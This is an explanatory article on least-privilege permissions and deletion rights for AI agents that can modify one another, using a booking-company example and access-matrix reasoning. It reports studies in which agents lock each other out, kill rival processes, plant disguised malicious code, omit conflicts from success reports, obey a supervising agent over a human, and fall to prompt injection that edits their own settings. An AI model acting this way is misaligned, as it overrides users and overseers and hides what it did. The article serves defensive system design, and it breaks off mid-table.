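# Least-privilege permissions and deletion rights for AI agents that can modify each other

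## What least privilege means when the users are AI agents

Least privilege is the computer security principle that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Engineers have applied it to users and ordinary software for about fifty years. It is harder to apply to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions over many steps, through tools such as a command line or a database client. It is harder still when several agents share one system, because an agent may be able to access the others.

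Consider a small company that runs an online booking service and has four agents to maintain it. The planner reads customers' requests and error reports, breaks them into tasks and hands the tasks out. The coder writes and tests changes to the program. The deployer installs finished versions on the live servers and takes them down again if they fail. The backup keeper copies the bookings database and the agents' own stored files every night, and restores them when something breaks. A first attempt at listing what each one needs might look like this:

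| Agent | Reads | Changes | Deletes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | customer requests, error reports, test results | the task list | finished tasks |
| Coder | its assigned tasks, the code repository | the code repository, a test server | files in the repository |
| Deployer | approved releases, server logs | the live servers | old releases |
| Backup keeper | the bookings database, the agents' stored files | the backup store | copies past their expiry date |

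Formally, no agent here has any right over another. But suppose the company keeps each agent's instructions as text files in the code repository, next to the program itself. The coder can write to the repository, so it can rewrite the instructions of the deployer, which holds the password for the live servers. Nobody at the company chose to give the coder that power, which it has because somebody saved the instructions in a repository it can write to.

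A *permission* is a right, held by one agent or person, to perform one kind of action on one thing, such as the coder's right to write to the repository. A *modify right* is a permission to change what another agent runs on, meaning its instructions, memory, settings, code, tools or credentials (the passwords and keys it uses to prove its identity). The coder has a modify right over the deployer. A *deletion right* is a permission to end an agent or destroy its stored state. The backup keeper would have one if its nightly clean-up could erase the planner's memory. To *override* an agent is to undo or replace its work or decisions, or to change what it does, without deleting it. Overriding can be legitimate, as when the deployer does its job by taking down a faulty release from the coder.

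### The 1975 principles

The usual statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was to limit damage, since an error can harm only what the faulty program can reach. They also wanted to make it easier to investigate what went wrong. For example, if only the deployer agent can write to the live servers, someone investigating a broken server has to read one agent's log instead of four.

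Three more of the paper's eight principles matter for agents. *Fail-safe defaults* means that a program starts with no access and someone adds permissions for stated reasons. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the company forgets to give the coder access to the test server, the first test fails and someone fixes the omission that day. But if the coder starts with full access and the company forgets to block the bookings database, nobody notices the mistake because nothing fails.

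*Complete mediation* is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder extended this beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then. For the backup keeper, the requirement matters most during recovery, because that is when it does its most powerful work, overwriting existing data with restored data, and when a hurried engineer is most likely to switch the checks off.

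*Separation of privilege* means requiring two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what they protect. Banks do this with safe-deposit boxes. At the booking company, the backup keeper could propose deleting last month's copies, and a person would have to confirm.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that these principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, and that a design that violates one should be reviewed carefully. The same approach makes sense for agents, since some violations will turn out to be necessary to get the work done.

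The same paper also includes a simpler version of the problem of the coder and the deployer. To determine whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X, one must check whether O'Hara has access to the file, whether O'Hara can change the rule about who has access, whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may change that rule, and so on. Similarly, the coder has no permission on the live servers, but it can change something that has that permission.

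### Lists, roles and capabilities

A system has to record its permissions somewhere, and most designs use some mixture of three methods.

An *access control list* is attached to the object it protects. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as a list of the principals authorized to access that object, where a principal is any entity to which a system grants permissions. The list for the live servers would have one entry, the deployer. These lists make it easy to find out who can access a given server, but finding everything the coder can access requires checking every list in the system.

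*Role-based access control* attaches permissions to roles, and a person or program gets them by holding the role. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses this definition for agents. The company might create a "release manager" role with the right to install software and assign it to the deployer. To replace the deployer, the company would then only need to reassign the role. But if a role includes a permission it doesn't need, every person or program that holds the role gets that permission too.

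A *capability* is an unforgeable token that both names a thing and permits its use. The system grants access to whoever presents the token, without checking a list. The planner could give the coder a token for only the files involved in one task. A holder can also pass on a token with narrower permissions than its own, which security engineers call attenuation. But if the token is just a string of characters in a file, anyone who can read the file can use it.

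All these methods record a decision about what each holder needs. When the holders are agents, that decision is difficult to make, and the methods do not help anyone make it.

### No fixed program to inspect

Companies have long given accounts to software such as payroll programs. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, such accounts are used by stable programs to reach predefined resources, while an agent turns a goal into actions and picks its tools as it goes.

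In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare AI agents with Android apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and declares which permissions it uses, and a reviewer can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to review, because the model in effect writes a new program for each task. There is also no developer to write the policy, only a user typing a request, who may know nothing about security. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, these obstacles to least privilege typically leave an agent with "uniform access to all tool calls", whether or not the task requires them.

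That outcome comes from builders' habits as much as from technical necessity. *Inside the Scaffold*, a 2026 source-code study of 13 coding agents, found that six of them fix their set of tools at the start and never change it. Only one, Prometheus, ties different tools to different decision points: the editing step gets five file tools, and the verification step can only run commands. So narrower designs are possible. Counting tools, however, is a poor way to measure privilege. Another agent in the study, mini-swe-agent, has a single tool, but that tool is a command line, which lets it read, search, edit and execute.

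### Tasks in ordinary language

In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in the user's session. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should have no write access. Nobody could have set either policy before the user typed the request.

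In practice, requests are vaguer than this. If the planner passes on "fix the double-booking problem", the coder may need only the repository. Or it may need to look at live bookings to find the cause, and someone may then have to correct the bad records. The necessary permissions become clear partway through the job. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) concludes that least privilege must therefore be applied repeatedly to an agent, as the model chooses each command, target and retry.

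Early evidence on whether a model could draw up the permission list itself before work starts is discouraging. Tu and Tu report that on AuthBench, a benchmark of this ability, frontier models both withheld access that the task required and granted access it didn't need.

### Choosing the bigger tool

Even if an agent might legitimately use every permission on its list, it can still use more power than a job needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in simulated scenarios, 544 in all. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three powerful ones, any of which could finish the task. Six of the models chose a powerful tool while narrow ones were still untried in more than 30% of scenarios. Three models did so in less than 10%.

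Errors made this worse. The narrow tools returned temporary faults, such as a dropped connection, on their first use. GPT-5.2, one of the three careful models, went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The exact rates probably don't carry over to newer models, but the pattern is still worth designing for because live systems often produce temporary faults.

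One obvious remedy is to tell the agent which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, rerunning the 544 scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager and can either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. Labels cut the premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools until each narrow tool had failed once. Adding an instruction to prefer least privilege worked better, but the best configuration still completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

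If the booking company's deployer has one tool that restarts a server and another that rebuilds all of them, the company should expect the deployer to use the second some day because the first timed out. A runtime gate, a check outside the model that blocks an action unless set conditions hold, will not prevent this if its conditions allow both actions.

### Text that changes what an agent does

A language model may treat a customer's message as an instruction, whereas an ordinary program treats it as data. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a bug report for an agent to read and follow, a technique security researchers call *prompt injection*. The planner reads customer messages all day, so anyone who can file a complaint can send it text.

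Agents would be much less useful if they were forbidden to act on what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent summarising one issue may find that the issue depends on a second one and reasonably decide to read that too. This differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, and the model often has little information about either.

*SudoBench* (2026) measured how much that information matters, using pairs of requests in which only one was authorized. Without context about authorization, the two requests in a pair looked identical, so no model could reliably tell them apart. By default, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. On the pairs that depended on where an instruction came from, adding source labels raised the success rate from 6.2% to 49.6%. Most of the remaining failures were refusals of legitimate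 work. With the labels, models passed 91.2% of the cases that called for a refusal but only 58.0% of those that called for action.

### Instructions and memory as files

The example of the coder's accidental power over the deployer is realistic. Coding agents commonly keep their standing instructions in plain-text files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes these files as sitting in the user's workspace. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent copies AGENTS.md into its prompt at the start of a session, where it stays for the whole session, and the agent can write the first version of the file itself. Two of the agents in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Cline and Gemini CLI, have a tool that lets the model add to its own standing instructions. An ordinary permission to write in a folder can therefore be a modify right over every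 agent that loads a file from it.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Planted text led the agent to edit its own settings file and add commands to the list it could run without asking anyone.

Editing an agent's instructions gives less control over it than one might assume. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested malicious memory files, written to make agents produce insecure code, on 36 programming tasks with three combinations of agent and model. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. But a model has to interpret instructions and may ignore them, while settings and credentials take effect without passing through a model. Once the Amp agent had put a command on the approved list, the surrounding software would run it without further judgment. A cautious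 designer counts both kinds of edit as modify rights but worries more about edits to settings and credentials.

### Current practice

In July 2026 Microsoft published guidance that fairly represents what careful companies now aim for. Each agent has its own identity and a named human owner. Roles are based on small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", rather than on teams or departments. The agent can use only tools on an approved list, and when a job needs more permissions, it gets them for a limited time. A companion piece, Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth*, adds that permissions should start at zero, which is the principle of fail-safe defaults, and recommends several narrow agents over one that does everything. The booking company's four agents follow that advice. Neither document reports measurements of how well its recommendations work.

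The July guidance is most useful on how agents end up with more access than their teams intended. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Then the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, so the team grants wider access and moves on. Microsoft also warns that access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can look harmless one integration at a time, while the combination allows actions that nobody approved.

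When there are several agents, permissions can combine across them. An agent's effective authority then matters, which is everything it can bring about, either directly or by changing other agents that hold further permissions. Someone checking the coder's row in the table would see a repository and a test server, and would have no reason to think about the live servers.

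## Listing the ways one agent can remove or override another

The booking company's first table records what each agent may do, but not what other agents may do to it. To find that out, a designer takes one agent at a time, lists everything it needs to keep working, and identifies which other agents can interfere with each item. This inventory is the first step in setting permissions.

An agent depends on at least nine things: its process (the running program), account (its login on a machine or service), credentials, instructions, memory, tools, task queue (the work waiting for it), finished work and registry entry. The rest of the system uses the registry entry to find the agent and send it tasks, so an agent without one can run normally but never receive any work.

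For each item, the designer asks who can stop, change, lock or delete it. The answers should come from the running system, because documents tend to describe intended permissions, which may differ from the actual ones. For a file, the designer checks the permissions on both the file and its folder, since on most Unix-type systems anyone who can write to a folder can delete the files in it, even files they cannot edit. For a process, the designer checks which accounts can stop it, which always include administrators. If a role grants any of these powers, the designer lists everyone who holds that role.

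Suppose the booking company runs all four agents on one of its live servers, each under its own account. The deployer has administrator rights there because it installs software. The agents' instructions and the registry are files in the code repository, which an outside service hosts along with the task list. The backups are on a separate machine. The inventory then looks like this, with each cell naming the other agents that can interfere:

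| Depends on | Planner | Coder | Deployer | Backup keeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | deployer: stop | deployer: stop | none | deployer: stop |
| Account | deployer: lock, delete | deployer: lock, delete | none | deployer: lock, delete |
| Credentials | deployer: change, delete | deployer: change, delete | none | deployer: change, delete |
| Instructions | coder: change, delete | none | coder: change, delete | coder: change, delete |
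| Memory | deployer: change, delete; backup keeper: change | deployer: change, delete; backup keeper: change | backup keeper: change | deployer: change, delete |
| Tools | deployer: change, delete | deployer: change, delete | none | deployer: change, delete |
| Task queue | none | planner: change | planner: change | planner: change |
| Finished work | none | deployer: delete | none | none |
| Registry entry | coder: change, delete | none | coder: change, delete | coder: change, delete |

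The company never gave any agent a right over another, but in 26 of the 36 cells another agent can interfere. The deployer accounts for 16 of those cells, nearly all because the agents run on a server it administers. The backup keeper's entries are easy to overlook. As part of its job, it can replace another agent's memory with an old copy, which erases everything that agent has learned since the copy was made.

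The table lists only direct powers and leaves out people. A real inventory would also need rows for the company's engineers and any scheduled scripts that clean up files or restart programs.

### Kinds of removal and override

Stopping, changing, locking and deleting have different consequences, and some of them are much easier to repair than others.

| Kind | What happens to the agent | Can someone reverse it? |
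| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | It ends, or its stored state is gone | Only from a copy made earlier |
| Suspension | Its process pauses with its state intact | Yes, by resuming it, but the lost time stays lost |
| Lockout | It still runs, but its account or rights no longer work | Yes, but only someone who still has administrator rights can do it |
| Starvation | Others use up the disk space, processor time or request quota it needs | Yes, once capacity is free, but missed deadlines stay missed |
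| Undoing of work | Its output disappears or gives way to something else | Only if an earlier version survives |
| Rewriting of instructions | It carries on with different aims | The file, yes; what the agent did in the meantime, often not |

Calling an override "reversible" can be misleading. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes a simulated release system in which two agents each prepared a software release on shared build machines. Each agent's written assignment covered only its own release, but its role let it cancel or restart the other's. Restarting a release discarded its finished jobs and gave up its place in the queue, which reduced the other agent's score from 100 to 0. The release could run again, but too late to meet its deadline.

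Whether agents use such a power depends heavily on the model and on how the choice appears to it. In Kanchi's main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted against the other agent's release in 52 of 52 episodes when the two were competing and the prompt both listed the action and stated its payoff. None of the three models in that test did so when the prompt left the action out, although the tool was still available. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never did it in 100 episodes across this system and a second one. They mostly cited harm and fairness, and only about 28% of the refusals mentioned that the resource belonged to another agent. An entry in the inventory therefore shows that an action is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

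A related problem is that suspension looks harmless to the agent doing it. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed something another running task already held, such as a network port, a lock file or a graphics processor. In one run, the model GLM-5.3 paused the other task's workers to free up processor time, called this "less destructive", and resumed them later. From a handful of such cases, Xie and colleagues suggest that agents find an action easier to justify when it seems reversible, but they did not measure how often this happens.

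The main results from Xie and colleagues cover 17 models and 268 cases. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the earlier task failed its health check. The rate ranged from 25.2% to 61.2% depending on the model and the software running it. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered anyway in 68.5% of those, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of real incidents, which seems right because every case contained a conflict by design.

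Agents deliberately interfered in 84.0% of runs when two tasks needed the same fixed name, such as a port number or a file path, and in 27.3% when the tasks competed for a resource that can be divided, such as processor time. A designer with limited time to list possible conflicts should therefore look first for names, ports and paths that two agents might both need. The agents' own reports are not a reliable way to find these conflicts. Among the runs in which an agent deliberately displaced another task and completed its own, 31.9% ended with a report of success that mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

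An agent can starve others of shared resources without targeting any of them. The booking company's table has no row for disk space, processor time or request limits because any agent can use them up for all the others. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Claude developer Anthropic, includes a test in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

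An agent can also deprive another of a shared resource by acting only on its own tasks. In Kanchi's second simulated system, two agents each had a security incident to resolve and needed the same specialist help, which went to the most severe incident. An agent could get the help by lowering the severity of the other's incident or by exaggerating the severity of its own, which its assignment allowed. A list of who can change whose incident would miss the second method. For every shared queue, a designer should also record who sets the priorities, including the priority of their own work.

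Agents can also undo each other's work indirectly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a retailer with two agents, one trying to keep products in stock and the other trying to keep cash available. The first orders three months of extra stock. The second delays the orders, so the first marks them all "critical". The second then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Neither agent has touched the other's process, files or account, and both meet their own targets while the company loses money.

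The inventory should also include coordination software, because it can block an agent or discard its work. *CoAgent* (2026) discusses two standard ways to keep simultaneous users of shared data from corrupting it. With locks, an agent may hold the data it is using until its whole task is finished, and every other agent that needs that data must wait. The alternative is to let all agents work at once and check for conflicts at the end, when a single conflict can make an agent lose all its work. These methods suit database transactions that last milliseconds, but an agent may work for an hour.

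Rewriting an agent's instructions is the hardest of the six methods to notice. A deleted or locked-out agent stops producing anything, so someone eventually notices. An agent with altered instructions still answers, takes tasks and passes its health checks. The edit may not change its behaviour much, as the tests of malicious memory files showed. If it does, restoring the old file is much easier than finding everything the agent did between the edit and the repair.

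### Three agents, one backend

Anthropic's best-known test in the same collection, from August 2026, shows several of these actions together and how little special access they require.

Each episode used three copies of one Claude model. Each copy ran on its own virtual machine in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A fourth virtual machine ran an application's backend (its server-side code), which was written in Python. The researchers told each copy to migrate the backend to a different programming language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. At the start, no copy had any information that the others existed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

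Only one version of the backend could be live at a time, so an agent that installed its own version undid another agent's work. Anthropic reports that every model it tested quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then began protecting their own work and sabotaging the others'. They repeatedly killed competing processes, disabled each other's accounts and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's.

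In many episodes, one agent won by locking the others out. It took away their administrator rights, locked their accounts, or refused their remote logins. None of these steps needs a software flaw or a stolen password, and companies take the same steps on the day an employee leaves. Having separate accounts and machines gave the agents little protection while each had administrator rights on the server they shared. In one episode, a copy of Claude Mythos Preview considered revoking the other two agents' rights, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues." It then weighed the idea against a deployment war that would leave the server unusable.

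Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. *Force* meant that one agent settled the matter by lockout. *Passivity* meant that all but one agent refused to continue. *Truce* meant that every agent agreed to a resolution, such as by standing down. The fourth group contained the episodes that never settled.

Most episodes with the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Anthropic attributes this to the models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Episodes with Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. About 118 of the 120 episodes with Claude Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce.

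The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that Anthropic counts as truces, one agent first ended the conflict by force, locking out the other two, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. While locked out, the two agents could do nothing for their users, and they regained access only because the agent that had taken it chose to return it. Anthropic also says that Mythos-class models "often successfully lock out other agents" before they resolve a conflict productively, and concludes that more capable models may simply take forceful action sooner. The figure doesn't show how many of the 118 truces began with a lockout, which someone assessing permissions would want to know.

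In the better truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, left written apologies, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In one apology, an Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

### The contest

Several Mythos 5 episodes ended differently. The agents proposed a contest, built the backend in each language, measured performance and agreed to keep the winner. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up their claim to the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

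In the contest, one agent overrode two others by proposing a decision and shaping it in its own favour. Because of that decision, the two agents stopped doing what their users had asked. The contest itself did not require anyone to delete, suspend or lock out anything.

The three users wanted the backend in different languages, so at least two of them were going to be disappointed. A performance test is a more sensible way to choose than a series of lockouts, but the agents should not have made the choice themselves. A user might have wanted Go because the company's engineers know it, and a speed test can't measure that. The agents that asked for a human left the decision with the people it belonged to. Anthropic counted both outcomes as truces.

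The inventory has no row for this kind of override, because it happened through messages and agreement, which no file or process permission governs. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a document that reports a model's test results, contains a smaller example from internal use. A human had told both a supervising agent and its subagent not to edit a running job. The supervisor told the subagent to edit it anyway, and the subagent cited that instruction as approval. At the booking company, the planner could likewise persuade the deployer to install a release that an engineer had put on hold. The inventory should therefore record, next to each agent's permissions, whose word that agent accepts and on what subjects.

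### How far the experiment generalises

The experiment was designed to produce conflict. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) lists the usual causes of conflict between agents: incompatible goals, competition for shared resources, partial information, fragmented authority and bad timing. Anthropic's set-up had at least the first four. The tasks could not all succeed, the agents shared one server, none knew about the others, and none was in charge. The agents were also copies of one model, so they were likely to react in similar ways. Each had administrator rights, so any of them could respond to a conflict by locking the others out.

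The results therefore show what agents can do with ordinary administrator rights once a conflict exists, but not how often such conflicts arise in real deployments. A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), makes this point and adds that contradictory tasks and root access (full administrator rights) rarely occur together in normal use. It gives no data for that, and root access at least is easy to imagine, because an agent that installs software often needs administrator rights. The booking company would in one respect be worse off than Anthropic's agents. All three of Anthropic's agents could fight back, but at the company only the deployer is an administrator, so it could win any struggle over the server with a single action.

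Anthropic says that a behaviour it had "observed in real-world deployment" inspired the experiment, but gives no details. The system card, published two months earlier, describes what may be the same behaviour, although Anthropic does not connect the two. While monitoring most of its internal use of Mythos 5, the company found one instance of what it calls a "multiagent turf war". Agents were working on maths problems, and a fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own. They wrongly believed that an automated safety filter was killing their processes. Anthropic calls such events very rare.

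One case is little evidence of how often such fights happen, but it weakens the objection that they need contradictory orders. These were independent agents solving maths problems, they shared a directory by accident, and nobody had told them to do incompatible things. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson predicts more such conflicts, arguing that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller mistakes may lead to conflict even in settings meant to be cooperative. The refusals by newer models that Kanchi reported are some evidence against this prediction, though they came from simulations and one of the two models may have recognised that it was in a test.

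The maths agents example also shows a gap in the booking company's table, which has one column for the coder. If the company starts a second coder to clear a backlog and runs both under the same account in the same folder, each can stop the other's process, overwrite its memory and delete its unfinished work. The table needs a column for each running copy, and someone has to update it whenever the company starts another.

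## Working out what permissions allow when agents can change each other

An agent can use one power to obtain another, and the inventory doesn't show this. For example, one cell records that the coder can change the deployer's instructions, and others record that the deployer can delete accounts. Someone has to combine these entries to see that the coder might be able to get an account deleted. That takes a few minutes for four agents, but a systematic method is needed for forty.

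### The access matrix

An *access matrix* is a table with a row for every agent and a column for everything an agent might act on, including the other agents. Each cell lists the permissions that the row's agent has over the column's item. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces the idea to work by Dennis, Van Horn and Lampson in the 1960s and 1970s. Each column of the matrix is an access control list, and each row is a list of capabilities.

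Suppose the booking company has cleaned up after its inventory. Each agent now runs on its own machine, and the deployer is no longer an administrator on the others' machines. The instruction files have left the repository, and only an engineer can restore another agent's memory. The company keeps three powers on purpose:

- The planner writes the coder's instructions, because they change with each project.
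- The coder writes the deployer's settings, because a new release may need different installation steps.
- The deployer may delete agents, because it retires old versions of them. Only engineers may start new ones.

| | Task list | Repository | Live servers | Backup store | Planner | Coder | Deployer | Backup keeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | write | – | – | – | – | modify | – | – |
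| Coder | read | write | – | – | – | – | modify | – |
| Deployer | – | read | write | – | delete | delete | – | delete |
| Backup keeper | – | – | – | write | – | – | – | – |

The next step is to draw an arrow from each agent to any agent it has the right to modify. Here the arrows run from the planner to the coder and from the coder to the deployer. The backup keeper has none.

Some arrows are easy to miss, such as those created by a permission on a folder. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) notes that on Multics, an early shared operating system, any program that could modify a directory could give itself access to everything beneath it. Permission to read can have the same effect as a modify right, because an agent that can read another's password can act as that agent. The backup keeper copies the other agents' stored files every night. If one of those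 files contained the deployer's password in readable form, the backup keeper would need an arrow to the deployer. The example assumes that the company keeps passwords out of its backups.

Arrows like these occur in ordinary work. Willison (2025) reported in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that coding agents sharing a workspace have been able to change each other's settings.

### Effective authority

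Write *P*(*a*) for the set of permissions that agent *a* holds directly. Write *R*(*a*) for the set containing *a* and every agent it can reach by following arrows. In the worst case, the effective authority of *a* is

*E*(*a*) = ⋃ *P*(*b*), taken over every *b* in *R*(*a*).

In words, it is the union of the direct permissions of every agent that *a* can reach, including *a*'s own. This is a worst case because it assumes that an agent with a modify right over another can get the other agent to use any of its permissions.

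A short search computes it:

1. Start a list with the agent's own name.
2. Take the next name on the list and add every agent it has an arrow to, skipping names already there.
3. Repeat until the list has no more names to check.
4. Collect the direct permissions of every agent on the list.

The planner's list starts with the planner itself. The search then adds the coder, because the planner has an arrow to it, and the deployer, because the coder has an arrow to it. The search stops there because the deployer has no outgoing arrows.

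| Agent | Agents it reaches, itself included | Deletion right held directly | Deletion right in effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | planner, coder, deployer | no | yes |
| Coder | coder, deployer | no | yes |
| Deployer | deployer | yes | yes |
| Backup keeper | backup keeper | no | no |

One agent holds the deletion right directly, and three hold it in effect. The planner, which reads customers' messages all day, has more effective authority than any other agent.

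The search is fast because it looks at each agent and each arrow at most once. With a thousand agents and five arrows from each, it takes about 6,000 steps per starting agent, or six million for all of them, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The calculation also works for agents even though they have no fixed program to inspect, because it includes everything an agent could do, whatever the model outputs.

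A plain union of permissions gives the wrong answer in two cases. The first is a permission with a limit. As Wei and Xiong point out, two agents that may each make one purchase can buy two things, but a union of their permissions contains "one purchase" only once. A designer has to add such limits together. The second is an action that needs two agents. If a deletion required a request from the deployer and an approval from the backup keeper, the planner could not cause the deletion, because it reaches only the deployer. An agent with arrows to both could cause it alone.

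Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, handle shared actions by finding, for each outcome, the smallest groups of participants that can produce it. They tested three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, against a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. OpenCode's Plan mode restricted the file-editing tool but could still produce the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode, because it kept the command line and could hand work to other agents that also had one. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removed the command line and could produce only 76 outcomes.

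Helper agents often had as much authority as the agents that started them. Chen and colleagues score each participant's authority from 0 to 1, with more credit for outcomes it can produce alone. In Codex and OpenCode, every helper scored the same as its parent. Splitting work among more agents therefore doesn't divide authority unless someone gives the new agents less of it. This is feasible, since Gemini CLI's investigator helper scored 0.115 in the default mode, compared with 0.527 for the main assistant.

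### Removing an arrow and closing a loop

If the company removes the coder's permission to write the deployer's settings and has an engineer write them instead, the arrow from the coder to the deployer disappears. The planner can still reach the coder, but neither can reach the deployer, so the number of agents that can delete others falls from three to one.

Removing the planner's arrow to the coder instead would leave two agents with the permission in effect, because the coder could still reach the deployer. To find the best arrow to remove, a designer can start from the agent with the dangerous permission and follow the arrows backwards. This shows every other agent that holds the permission in effect and which arrows they all depend on. Here, the planner and the coder both depend on the arrow into the deployer.

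Now suppose the company keeps the coder's arrow and adds another. The planner needs regular updates, and the deployer's job is to install software, so someone lets the deployer update the planner's program. With this seemingly minor convenience, the arrows form a loop from planner to coder to deployer and back to planner.

All agents in a loop have the same effective authority. If *a* and *b* are any two agents in the loop, *a* can reach *b* and therefore everything that *b* can reach, so *R*(*b*) is contained in *R*(*a*). Likewise, *b* can reach *a*, so *R*(*a*) is contained in *R*(*b*). The two sets are therefore equal, and so are *E*(*a*) and *E*(*b*).

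In the example, all three agents can now write to the task list, the repository and the live servers, and delete agents. The deployer gained the planner's and coder's permissions from one new arrow, although nobody changed a cell for the task list or the repository. The three agents are now no safer against takeover than one agent with every permission, so least privilege among them is lost. The separate permissions still protect against some accidents. If the planner mistakenly tries to overwrite a live server, the attempt will fail, because the planner can do so only through the other agents.

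A loop can be much longer than this one, and there might be no single team that knows about all of its arrows. Running the search from every agent finds loops of any length, because two agents are in a loop together exactly when each appears on the other's list.

### When agents can change the permissions

So far we have treated the matrix as fixed, but in many systems it can change while the agents work, because an agent can share a file it owns or start a helper and give it some of its own permissions. The search then gives the right answer only for the current matrix, so the designer also needs to know whether some sequence of allowed steps could later give a permission to an agent that shouldn't have it.

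*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave this question its standard form. In its model, a system has an access matrix and a fixed list of commands that change it. Each command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then makes one or more of six basic changes: adding or removing a right, creating or destroying a subject (an active party, such as an agent), and creating or destroying an object. For example, a command might check that an agent owns a file and then add "read" to another agent's cell for that file.

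A right *leaks* when a command enters it into a cell that didn't have it. A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can make that right leak. Ordinary sharing causes leaks all the time, so a leak isn't necessarily bad. Checking safety is useful for rights that should stay where they are, such as the deployer's right to delete agents.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A subject represents each cell, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. Rights that subjects hold over themselves represent the symbols in the cells and the machine's current state. The commands change these rights to reproduce the machine's steps, and create a new subject whenever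 the tape has to grow. One particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can decide safety for every such system.

Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors in arguments elsewhere in the original paper, neither of which affects the main result.

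The theorem rules out a tool that can check every possible permission system, but a designer can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this with the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can prove that a particular grammar isn't, and most programming languages have grammars that pass a standard test. Similarly, a designer who can choose the rules for changing permissions can choose rules that are easy to check.

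Harrison and colleagues identified two restricted cases in which an algorithm does exist. *Decidability* (2014), a set of university course slides, lists further cases.

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm decide safety? | What it means for a designer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | Don't adopt a flexible permission system and expect to check it afterwards |
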